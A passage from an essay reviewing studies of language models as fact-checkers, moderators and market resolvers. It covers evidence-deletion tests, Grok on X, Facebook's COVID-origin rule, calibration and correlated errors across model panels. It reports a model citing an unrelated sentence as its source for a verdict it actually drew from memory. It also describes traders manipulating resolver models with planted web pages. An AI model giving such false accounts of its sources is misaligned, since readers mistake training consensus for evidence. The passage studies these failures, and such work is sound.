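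Copying makes a retraction harder for a model to handle. If the Dunmoor newspaper retracts its report of four deaths, the reprints on other sites lose their support too, even though those sites haven't retracted anything. If a second reporter had separately confirmed a death with the hospital, that report would still stand. Park and colleagues told their models exactly which statement to disregard, but a model that finds 34 uncorrected reprints has to infer that the retraction applies to them.

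## Models as fact-checkers, moderators and referees: what tests have found

A program that only counted texts would do well on most tests of fact-checking. If a test has 1,000 claims and the text consensus is right about 950 of them, the program scores 95 per cent, and a perfect judge of evidence can beat it by only five points. A test meant to distinguish the two needs many claims on which most texts are wrong, like the date of the Dunmoor footbridge. Its claims also need dates, because a model may have read the answer in training or may find a published fact-check when it searches. The testers also have to change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. Most published tests do only one of these things, which limits what their scores can show.

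### Removing the evidence

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a claim and the numbered sentences of a document. The model judged whether the document supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information, and listed the sentences it based its answer on. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds of deletions.

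A model that relied only on the document would soon switch to "not enough information", and its accuracy against the original right answer would fall to zero. The table shows the results on FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote to be checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns follow from the shares of accuracy that Deng and colleagues report.

| Model | Accuracy with all sentences (%) | After one deletion (%) | After four deletions (%) |
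|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 47 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87 | 39 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83 | 27 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 | 20 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96 | 86 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 96 | 1 | 0 |

Deng and colleagues' figures suggest that some off-the-shelf models draw on memory, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that such models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence they are given. A document often contains several sentences that support the same fact, so a model that keeps its verdict after one is deleted may have found another. The results after four deletions are more informative. By then, two of the four off-the-shelf models had almost stopped giving the original answer. Llama and GPT-4o mini had not, so they probably drew on memory. On claims from scientific papers, which a model is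 less likely to have memorised, even Llama kept only 7 per cent of its original accuracy.

The last two rows show why accuracy alone is a poor test. Both versions of Llama got 96 per cent of the claims right when they had the whole document. The first had trained only on claims with their evidence. The second had also trained on the same claims with the evidence deleted, and had learned to answer "not enough information" in those cases. When the test removed the evidence, the first version kept giving verdicts, while the second answered "not enough information". The comparison is a little unfair to the first version, because its training included no claims that called for abstention. The second version was also less accurate on a set of climate claims, getting 75 per cent right compared with 84 per cent for the first.

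These models date from 2024 and 2025, but a newer test found a milder form of the same behaviour. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the evidence for 300 claims with material written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the claims, and a model with 27 billion did so on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the ones the same model had given with the proper evidence, and most were correct.

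A model isn't always wrong to answer from memory. Deleting a sentence about Queen doesn't make it any less certain that Queen is a British rock band. But the model misleads readers if it answers from memory and cites a document as its source. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, Llama kept its verdict about Queen after the supporting sentence was removed, and cited an unrelated sentence as its reason. A reader who trusts such a citation mistakes the consensus in the training data for new evidence.

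### When the answer is in the prompt

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of models as political fact-checkers. The researchers asked 15 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 (all since superseded), to give claims one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by macro F1. For each rating, this measure combines how often the model is right when it gives that rating with the share of claims with that rating that it correctly identifies. The results are then averaged across the ratings, and a perfect score is 1.

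From memory alone, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, from a baseline that Stanford gives as 0.27. The two Gemini models with search scored lower than their standard counterparts, but they hardly ever cited a web page, so their scores are weak evidence of the value of searching. With the curated summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90, and the average gain across models was 233 per cent.

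That gain is less impressive than it looks, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. In 98 per cent of cases, the six summaries in the prompt included the one about the claim being checked, and it usually came first. A program that copied the verdict from the top summary, without reading any evidence, would also have scored well. Because the models did not need to reason about the information to find the answer, the experiment can't establish DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that models are held back by a lack of good information and not by how they reason about it. It does show that looking up an existing fact-check works much better than relying on a model's memory of one, which is useful because old rumours often return.

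Ordinary search can lead to the same shortcut. With search enabled, GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 per cent of its answers. In these cases, the model's agreement with PolitiFact provides little further evidence that the verdict is correct, and the test would mark the model right for agreeing even if PolitiFact had made a mistake.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses a better design. Its researchers took fact-checkers' articles, used a language model to delete every sentence that stated or strongly implied the verdict, and then made corrupted versions of what remained. A model given the corrupted article should change its answer. The cleaned articles may still reveal the verdict, because a fact-checker who has decided that a claim is false mostly writes down the evidence against it.

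Keeping published verdicts out of a test is hard even when the testers try. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking company Lenz gave 1,000 claims that its users had submitted since May 2026 to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. All five could search, and the researchers blocked Lenz's own site wherever the software allowed. The site still appeared among the sources in 39 of the 5,000 runs, and in ten of these the model cited Lenz's verdict on the claim it was judging. The study has no correct answers to score the models against, but on 34 claims one model answered "True" and another "False", so at least one of them was wrong.

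### What a score leaves out

Fact-checkers mostly write about claims that turn out to be false. For *Scaling Truth* (2025), Qazi, Khan and colleagues collected 125,215 claims that fact-checkers had rated plainly false and 12,178 that they had rated plainly true. A program that always answered "false" would be right about 91 per cent of the time, so the researchers drew a more even sample of 5,000 claims in 47 languages, 59 per cent of them false.

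One study tested nine models that are now outdated. Llama 2 7B gave a definite verdict on up to 88 per cent of the claims and was right in about 60 per cent of those verdicts, hardly better than always answering "false". GPT-4o was right in up to 89 per cent of its definite verdicts, but could leave more than 60 per cent of the claims undecided. On these figures, Llama would misjudge about 35 of every 100 claims and GPT-4o about 4, although Llama would also give more right answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. A newspaper that publishes verdicts would want GPT-4o, while an editor who needs a rough first sort of a thousand rumours might accept Llama's errors.

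A test can also err in the opposite direction, by including only false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on ten false news claims in January 2026 and found that they repeated the claims more than 28 per cent of the time. A chatbot that denied everything would have had a perfect score, even though it would also have denied true reports, such as that of Nicolás Maduro's capture that month.

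### Before and after a fact-check appears

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on claims too new for anyone to have already checked. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to the models just before publishing their article, then again afterwards. They tested Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) through the companies' developer APIs.

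Full Fact reported in August that it found 39 major errors in the first five months. Most involved pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated.

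After the articles appeared, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right. Grok also corrected its answer about a fake picture of burning ambulances, citing Full Fact. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still described real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then incorrectly stated that he was not the mayor.

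OpenAI objected that the test did not reproduce what ordinary ChatGPT users see, and that some questions contained links to posts instead of the pictures. Google said that its models in the test were out of date and that its public website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its check only after Full Fact had contacted it, when the articles were already online, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered on the first day.

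In some of these cases, the model's answer plainly came from a published fact-check, because the model cited it. In others the source is less certain, since several outlets may debunk a picture in the same week. Full Fact could test whether publication affects the models' answers by delaying a random half of its articles for a few days, though a fact-checker might reasonably refuse to leave a falsehood uncorrected for an experiment.

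ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, three times on 27 February 2026, the day before the war between Iran and a US–Israeli coalition began. Grok mentioned it 147 times the next day and 214 times the day after that. By 8 April the total had reached 560 mentions, in 17 languages.

This is good news if Factnameh was right. Its staff had traced footage of a bombed girls' school to the town of Minab while other accounts were placing it in Afghanistan or Pakistan, and Grok's replies brought that finding to people who would never have visited a Persian website. But hundreds of replies that repeat one service's finding all come from one source, and a reader who sees them in several languages could easily mistake them for wide agreement. The arrangement also depends on whether fact-checkers let AI companies'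 crawlers read their sites. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6 per cent of fact-checking organisations blocked these crawlers, and another 22.6 per cent did not know whether they did.

### Grok, Perplexity and Community Notes

*@Grok Is This True?* found that the Grok and Perplexity bots on X gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had checked in 2025. One bot rated the post true and the other rated it false in 13.6 per cent of cases. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64 per cent of the time.

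A later version of the study, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent). The fact-checkers disagreed so often that many of the posts had no expert consensus to score a model against, so the 57.9 per cent figure does not measure Grok's accuracy.

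X's Community Notes system lets users write short notes on posts and displays a note if enough other users rate it helpful. Wack and Warren compared it with Grok on 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Only 15.6 per cent of the posts had received any note, and 3.3 per cent displayed one. Bobek and colleagues also found limited overlap in the exchanges they studied from spring 2025. Grok had given about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note.

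Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 per cent to be true. Community Notes can't confirm this, because it never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate, although contributors had written 2,981 of them on posts in the study. A missing note is poor evidence that a post is accurate, since most false posts probably have none either. Perplexity's search model, which the researchers used as a check, agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones.

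Readers could seldom check these verdicts. Grok named a source or gave a link in 30.4 per cent of its answers. Another 59.8 per cent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no support. Readers cannot tell from a phrase like "multiple reports confirm" whether the reports are independent or reprints of the same story.

A wrong answer from Grok can become a popular claim. In July 2025 an Associated Press photographer took a picture of a girl seeking food at a community kitchen in Gaza. When users asked Grok about the photograph that month, it replied that the picture showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Users repeated Grok's answer and called for X to flag the genuine photograph as misinformation.

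### Facebook's rule on the origin of COVID-19

A moderator who gets a fact wrong can remove the posts that would have corrected it. Human moderators provide the clearest example of this risk. Early in the pandemic, Facebook removed false claims that could cause physical harm, such as false cures. Facebook's *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020) treated theories about the virus's origin separately, leaving them to the company's fact-checking partners. If they rated a post false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and attached a warning.

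After consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, Facebook announced on 8 February 2021 that it would now remove additional "debunked claims". It added the announcement to an earlier company post, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020). The list began with the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" and also included the claim that vaccines cause autism. On 26 May, the company stopped removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, citing "ongoing investigations" and the advice of public health experts.

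When Facebook announced its rule in February 2021, there was real evidence against the claim. Kristian Andersen and colleagues had argued in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020, based on features of the virus's genome, that it had not been constructed in a laboratory. But investigators had not established where the virus came from, and a team convened by the WHO was still working in Wuhan. When that team's report appeared at the end of March 2021, the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses remained open.

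By late May the American government had acknowledged that its intelligence agencies were divided over whether covid-19 came from a laboratory accident or natural infection from an animal, and President Biden had given them 90 days to look again. Lowyat's *Facebook Will No Longer Ban Posts Claiming COVID 19 Was Man Made*, which relies on the BBC, also mentions an intelligence report that three researchers at the Wuhan laboratory went to hospital in November 2019.

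None of this showed that anyone had made the virus. A laboratory can accidentally release a natural virus it has collected, so evidence of an accident is only weak evidence of manufacture. News reports blurred the distinction between a laboratory origin and manufacture. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) describes the old rule as a ban on posts suggesting that the virus had emerged from a laboratory, a broader claim than the one on Facebook's list.

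The reversal is therefore no evidence that the claim was true. Facebook's mistake was to treat a claim that was probably false as one that investigators had ruled out. If a platform removes twenty claims that each have a 5 per cent chance of being true, it should expect to remove one true claim. That risk may be worth taking to remove a false cure that could quickly kill someone. It is much harder to justify for a theory about origins, which Facebook had classed as not directly harmful a year earlier. Facebook had also been using a milder remedy, the warning label.

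A model that moderated by text consensus would probably have made the same mistake, because in February 2021 it would have found many pages in which respected bodies called the claim debunked. To avoid the mistake, the model would have had to detect that these pages gave good reasons to doubt the claim but no established account of where the virus came from. A model with a March 2021 knowledge cutoff might also have kept enforcing the rule after May.

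### What platforms now leave to models

By 2020, when a fact-checker rated a story false, Facebook's software looked for copies of it. Rosen reports that in March 2020 about 4,000 fact-checking articles led to warnings on some 40 million posts, or roughly 10,000 per article. The software only had to recognise claims that a person had already judged, so that person's errors spread as widely as their correct verdicts.

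Newer systems leave more of the judgement to a model, as in Meta's tests of language models for enforcing its rules. On X, automated writers have contributed to Community Notes since September 2025. Indicator, a publication about online deception, calculated that they wrote an average of 11 per cent of the notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18 per cent in the first weeks of January 2026. One such writer, described in a research abstract that Human Progress reprints, searches the web and X, examines images and video, and drafts a note with context. Human contributors still rate the notes, and their ratings determine which ones X displays.

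There may be fewer of those people in future. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before X introduced Grok to project the trend in Community Notes. In the three months afterwards, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Something else may have caused part of the decline, since the study compares X only with its own past. If Grok is replacing the notes, though, it is also reducing the supply of human checks it could draw on.

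### Markets that pay out on "credible reporting"

Most fact-checkers treat published reports as evidence of what happened, but some betting contracts let the reports decide the outcome. Polymarket's contract on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit was to pay out on "yes" if anyone photographed or filmed him in one between 22 May and 30 June 2025. As Omelchenko reported in *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, the contract left the decision to a "consensus of credible reporting", and several major news outlets had described Zelenskyy's outfit at the NATO summit as a suit.

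The contract nevertheless paid out on "no". According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the market first resolved to "yes" on 1 July, but traders disputed that and the question went to UMA, a system in which holders of a crypto token vote on contested outcomes. In May UMA had decided that a similar outfit was not a suit. This time, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, "no suit" received 93.25 per cent of the vote and "yes" 5.44 per cent, and the market closed on 8 July after $242 million of trading.

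Losing traders accused large token holders of manipulating the vote. The published percentages can't show whether they did, because 93 per cent of tokens may represent many people or only a few. The voters may also have been following their own precedent. Traders seem to have expected this, since in the final days a "yes" share, which would have paid a dollar, never cost more than 20 cents. By then the price reflected how traders expected the voters to decide, and depended little on the jacket itself or on what newspapers had called it.

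A more basic weakness of a rule based on reporting is that reporters do not write to resolve prediction markets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power, which also counted his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". If he were stuck in a lift for half an hour and missed a meeting, a strict reader could claim that the condition had been met. Newspapers might report the incident, but none would say whether it satisfied the contract. Thousands of markets close every month, so some will depend on questions like this, for which there is no reporting to count.

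Some people in the industry want language models to decide instead. a16z crypto, an investor in the field, describes a proposal to write a particular model and prompt into each contract when trading opens. Everyone could then inspect the model and prompt in advance, and nobody could switch to a more favorable model later. But anyone with money on the outcome could also practice manipulating the model. Thomas Germain changed chatbots' answers within a day by publishing one joke page, and a trader with a large bet would have far more reason to try. A model fixed in advance would have no information about later events except what it found by searching, so it would be exposed to such pages.

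Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, argues that a market with a single model as judge inherits all of that model's weaknesses, with nothing to correct them, and tests groups of models as an alternative. Any such test needs a standard of correctness. If researchers use Polymarket's final outcomes, a model that read the suit contract literally and answered "yes" would count as wrong, and one that imitated the token holders as right.

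### How verdicts change readers' trust

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) measured how a model's verdicts affect readers' trust in political headlines. In two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about them, and then rated them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and opened each reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Some versions used left-leaning sources and others used right-leaning ones. Participants in the first study tried both kinds, and those in the second chose one.

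| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. People were less swayed when the chatbot endorsed a false headline, perhaps because they already had some reason to doubt it. The researchers did not assign the wrong verdicts at random, so the headlines the chatbot misjudged may also have been unusually hard for readers to judge.

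The chatbots were right about 80 to 91 per cent of the headlines. An ordinary chatbot would probably be less accurate on fresh rumours, because the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the chatbots were instructed to consult such sites. At that level of accuracy, readers benefited on average. Based on the first study's figures, and leaving "Unverifiable" aside, a checker improves trust in true headlines if it is right about more than 51 per cent of them.

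However, an average over many headlines does not show who gets misled. The chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when different people asked about the same headline. If a model is wrong about a headline because most texts are wrong, it will mislead almost everyone who asks. Human advisers who were right just as often, but made mistakes on different headlines from one another, would leave some people better informed about every headline.

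Participants' trust in headlines moved toward the chatbot's verdict even when they saw the chatbot as politically distant from themselves, although such a chatbot raised trust less for true headlines that were also politically distant. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

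An earlier experiment shows the risk of using a checker that abstains or errs too often on true stories. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) used a version of ChatGPT that labelled only 15 per cent of true headlines as true, according to He and colleagues. GPT-5.1 did far better, but its "Unverifiable" verdicts still lowered trust in three of the four comparisons, though not always by a statistically significant amount. Many readers seem to take "I can't tell" as a mild form of "no". A model that abstains could reduce this effect by explaining what it looked for and what kind of record would settle the matter.

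## What a model's confidence, and agreement between models, can show

A model that checks claims can attach a probability to each verdict. These probabilities are well calibrated if verdicts given with 90 per cent confidence are correct 90 per cent of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is different from accuracy. If half the claims in a batch are true and a model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to every one, it is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which claims to believe.

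### Measuring calibration

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use two common measures. For the expected calibration error, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better on both.

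Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets six right. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the model had said 60 per cent each time, its score would have been 0.24. In general, a model that states a probability p and is right with probability q has an expected score of

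(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term penalizes misstated confidence. It is zero only when p equals q, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. The second term remains even when p equals q, but it is small for a model that is nearly always right. A very accurate model can therefore have a better Brier score than a better-calibrated but less accurate one.

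### How a good average can hide the problem

If a model assigns 90 per cent confidence to 700 claims and is right about 630 of them, its calibration looks perfect overall. But it can still be overconfident about some types of claim and underconfident about others.

| Claims | Number | Right | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and widely investigated | 500 | 490 | 98% | 0.026 |
| One day old, with a single origin | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0.25 |
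| All | 700 | 630 | 90% | 0.09 |

Someone who relies on the model for the first-day claims expects 20 errors and gets 60. Its Brier score on those claims is no better than if it had given every claim a probability of 50 per cent. Its confidence is too low on the old claims, which cancels out its overconfidence on the first-day claims in the average.

A second model would be far more useful if it gave the same verdicts but assigned them 98 per cent confidence on the old claims and 70 per cent on the new ones. The expected calibration error over all 700 claims is zero for both models, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second model has a better Brier score, 0.074 compared with 0.09, but a researcher who saw only the first model's score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

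The average also depends on the mix of claims in the test. If users asked the first model about 100 old claims and 600 new ones, it would be right 74 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence would still be 90 per cent. Researchers therefore need to check calibration separately for each type of claim.

### Measurements on recent models

The same pattern appears in real tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions written by hand and kept private. A quarter were about objects moving in space, a quarter about mathematics and a quarter about the exact words of well-known books. The rest were about facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25 per cent confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1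 Pro had the best (lowest) score, 0.103, and five models did worse than random guessing.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. It was severely overconfident about the spatial and book questions but slightly underconfident about the unknowable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident about all four types. With only 50 questions of each type, small differences between models mean little, but these two models would clearly need different corrections.

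A model's calibration can also differ between confidence levels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found expected calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and concluded that no model was well calibrated. At the highest confidence level, however, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008, while Gemini's was 0.12. A user could therefore trust GPT-5.2's most confident answers on this task but not Gemini's, although the two models had the same average error.

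A change of task can have a similar effect. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a short quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 per cent and was right 97.1 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was just as confident but right only 84.3 per cent of the time. In a harder test, the models answered 41 questions from a folder of invented financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 83 per cent when the folder held only relevant documents and 79 per cent when it also held irrelevant ones. Its good calibration on the quiz would have carried over to this test only if its confidence had fallen too, and Sánchez reports that confidence on this test was much the same for right and wrong answers. The test is small, and some of its findings depend on how strictly the answers are graded.

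Newer models have replaced most of these. None of the three tests sorts claims by age or number of origins, so they can't show how well any model would do on the 200 first-day claims.

### Four signals of confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is only one way to estimate that confidence. It works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and training can affect how confident a model sounds as well as the information it contains.

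Software with access to a model's calculations can use token probability, the probability the model gave to each piece of its answer. A low value can mean that the model also gave substantial probability to different answers, or only that the same answer can be phrased in many ways.

A third signal is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If a model has not learned when the Dunmoor footbridge opened, it may output 1931, then 1928, then 1937.

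Semantic entropy, as used in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), measures how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. Answers that mean the same thing are grouped together, and if a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Ten answers that split five, three and two between three dates have an entropy of 1.49 bits. Ten differently worded sentences that all give 1931 have an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary wrong answers, which they call confabulations, rather than errors that a model makes consistently.

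### Why these signals miss errors in the corpus

Two hypothetical towns each have a bridge and a hundred web pages that copy the bridge's date from the town's brochure. One brochure has the right date and the other has a wrong one. A model trained on both sets of pages learns the two dates in the same way. It gives them similar token probabilities, states similar confidence in them, and repeats each one every time it is asked. These signals measure how strongly the model favors an answer, and the copies make it favor both dates equally. A signal that is as likely to be high for the wrong date as for the right one has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that a date is right.

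Confidence and agreement can show that a corpus is divided. A model that has learned 1931 from 900 texts and 1934 from 100 may answer 1934 one time in ten, which gives its answers an entropy of 0.47 bits. This is a useful hint that the question needs research. But the entropy would be the same whichever date was correct, so it doesn't show which one to believe.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a minimum rate of false statements for models that are calibrated predictors of facts, even under ideal conditions. The argument concerns rare facts, where a model has to guess because it can't reliably distinguish them from plausible inventions. A popular error differs because the corpus states it many times. Pretraining rewards a model for fitting the corpus, so a model can fit it perfectly and confidently repeat the error.

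*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adds that the minimum applies to models that have only been pretrained, since later training can teach a model to decline to answer. It also reprints a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and notes that later training can make models less calibrated.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how poorly the signals detect self-consistent errors. They called an error self-consistent if a model's usual answer and 15 further samples were all the same wrong answer. They tested how well several methods separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means the method ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

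| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Detector trained on the model's internal activity | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The result for semantic entropy almost follows from the definition, because an error repeated in every sample has an entropy near zero, and a right answer can't have a much lower one. The other rows are more informative. Token probability, the model's own judgement and the trained detector all stayed above chance but lost much of their value.

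Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples on these questions, but about as many self-consistent errors. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that repeated sampling can't catch.

Not all such errors come from the corpus. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 per cent of the time. If Qwen had learned these errors from web pages, a model trained on similar pages would probably have shared them more often, although Llama's larger size may partly explain the low rate. Tan and colleagues do not determine the cause. Their second model helped because most of these errors were specific to one model, and it might help less with an error repeated on hundreds of pages.

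Longer reasoning can make a model's mistakes more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. On one set of mathematics problems, two random wrong answers from the smaller model matched 51 per cent of the time with reasoning and 38 per cent without it. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons. It also made the models wrong less often, so taking the majority answer from several samples remained about as useful overall.

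Althoubi then tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight in the vote, on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations did significantly better than a plain majority vote. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one confidence signal, high token probability, predicted right answers when the model answered without reasoning but wrong answers when it used reasoning.

Althoubi also summarises a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 48 per cent of the hard science questions on which more than 80 per cent of its samples agreed. Students ran the study and did not record the exact model versions, so the figure is rough. Some of the agreement came from a preference for answer options in certain positions, an effect that testers can remove by shuffling the options.

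### Polling several models

A panel of different models might correct mistakes that a single model repeats. How much the panel helps depends on how often its members are wrong on the same questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by giving five small open models two styles of prompt each. The judges chose the better of two responses in 1,133 cases with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of sources, and to 3.4 and 2.9 on two other datasets. These numbers measure how much information the votes contain and do not predict how often the majority is right.

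Better models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Across the six leading models in the study, two models from different companies shared errors about as much as two from Google did, so the number of companies represented on a panel is a poor measure of its independence.

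Adding the five small models to these six made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and raised its majority accuracy from 90 to 91.5 per cent. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3 per cent. Weaker members can add independent information to a panel while also reducing its accuracy.

A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, makes this trade-off exact for two models that check the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

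p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose each of two models accepts 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4 per cent of false claims. At a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found within model families using one method, the share is 9.8 per cent. At 0.26, their average across families, it is 8.2 per cent. If each model accepted only 10 per cent of false claims, the share would be 4.2 per cent even at the higher correlation. In their measurements, pairing models from different families made little or no difference to the number of shared mistakes, and whether it rose or fell depended on the method.

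Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the truth. It involves prompting each model with a claim and its opposite, such as "The bridge opened before 1933" and "The bridge opened in 1933 or later". A model that labels both true must be wrong about one of them. But a model that has learned 1931 from the brochure labels the first true and the second false. Those answers are consistent, so the test doesn't detect the error.

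Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that polling language models did little to improve truthfulness. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions 25 times each and tried five ways of combining the answers. No method consistently beat a single answer across four sets of questions. On questions about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, every method did about as well as a coin toss, which is reasonable because combining answers can't add information that none of the models has.

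The tests were too small to rule out modest gains. One model's accuracy on 100 factual questions rose from 74 to 80 per cent with a majority vote, a gain well within the margin of error. The worst results came from 35 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test whose makers had discarded questions that leading models could answer. Models are bound to look worse than chance on yes-or-no questions chosen this way.

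Two other findings depend less on the choice of questions. When the researchers showed models a string of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models chose the same letter more often than they would by chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this agreement. Models were also much better at predicting how other models would answer than at predicting whether an answer was right.

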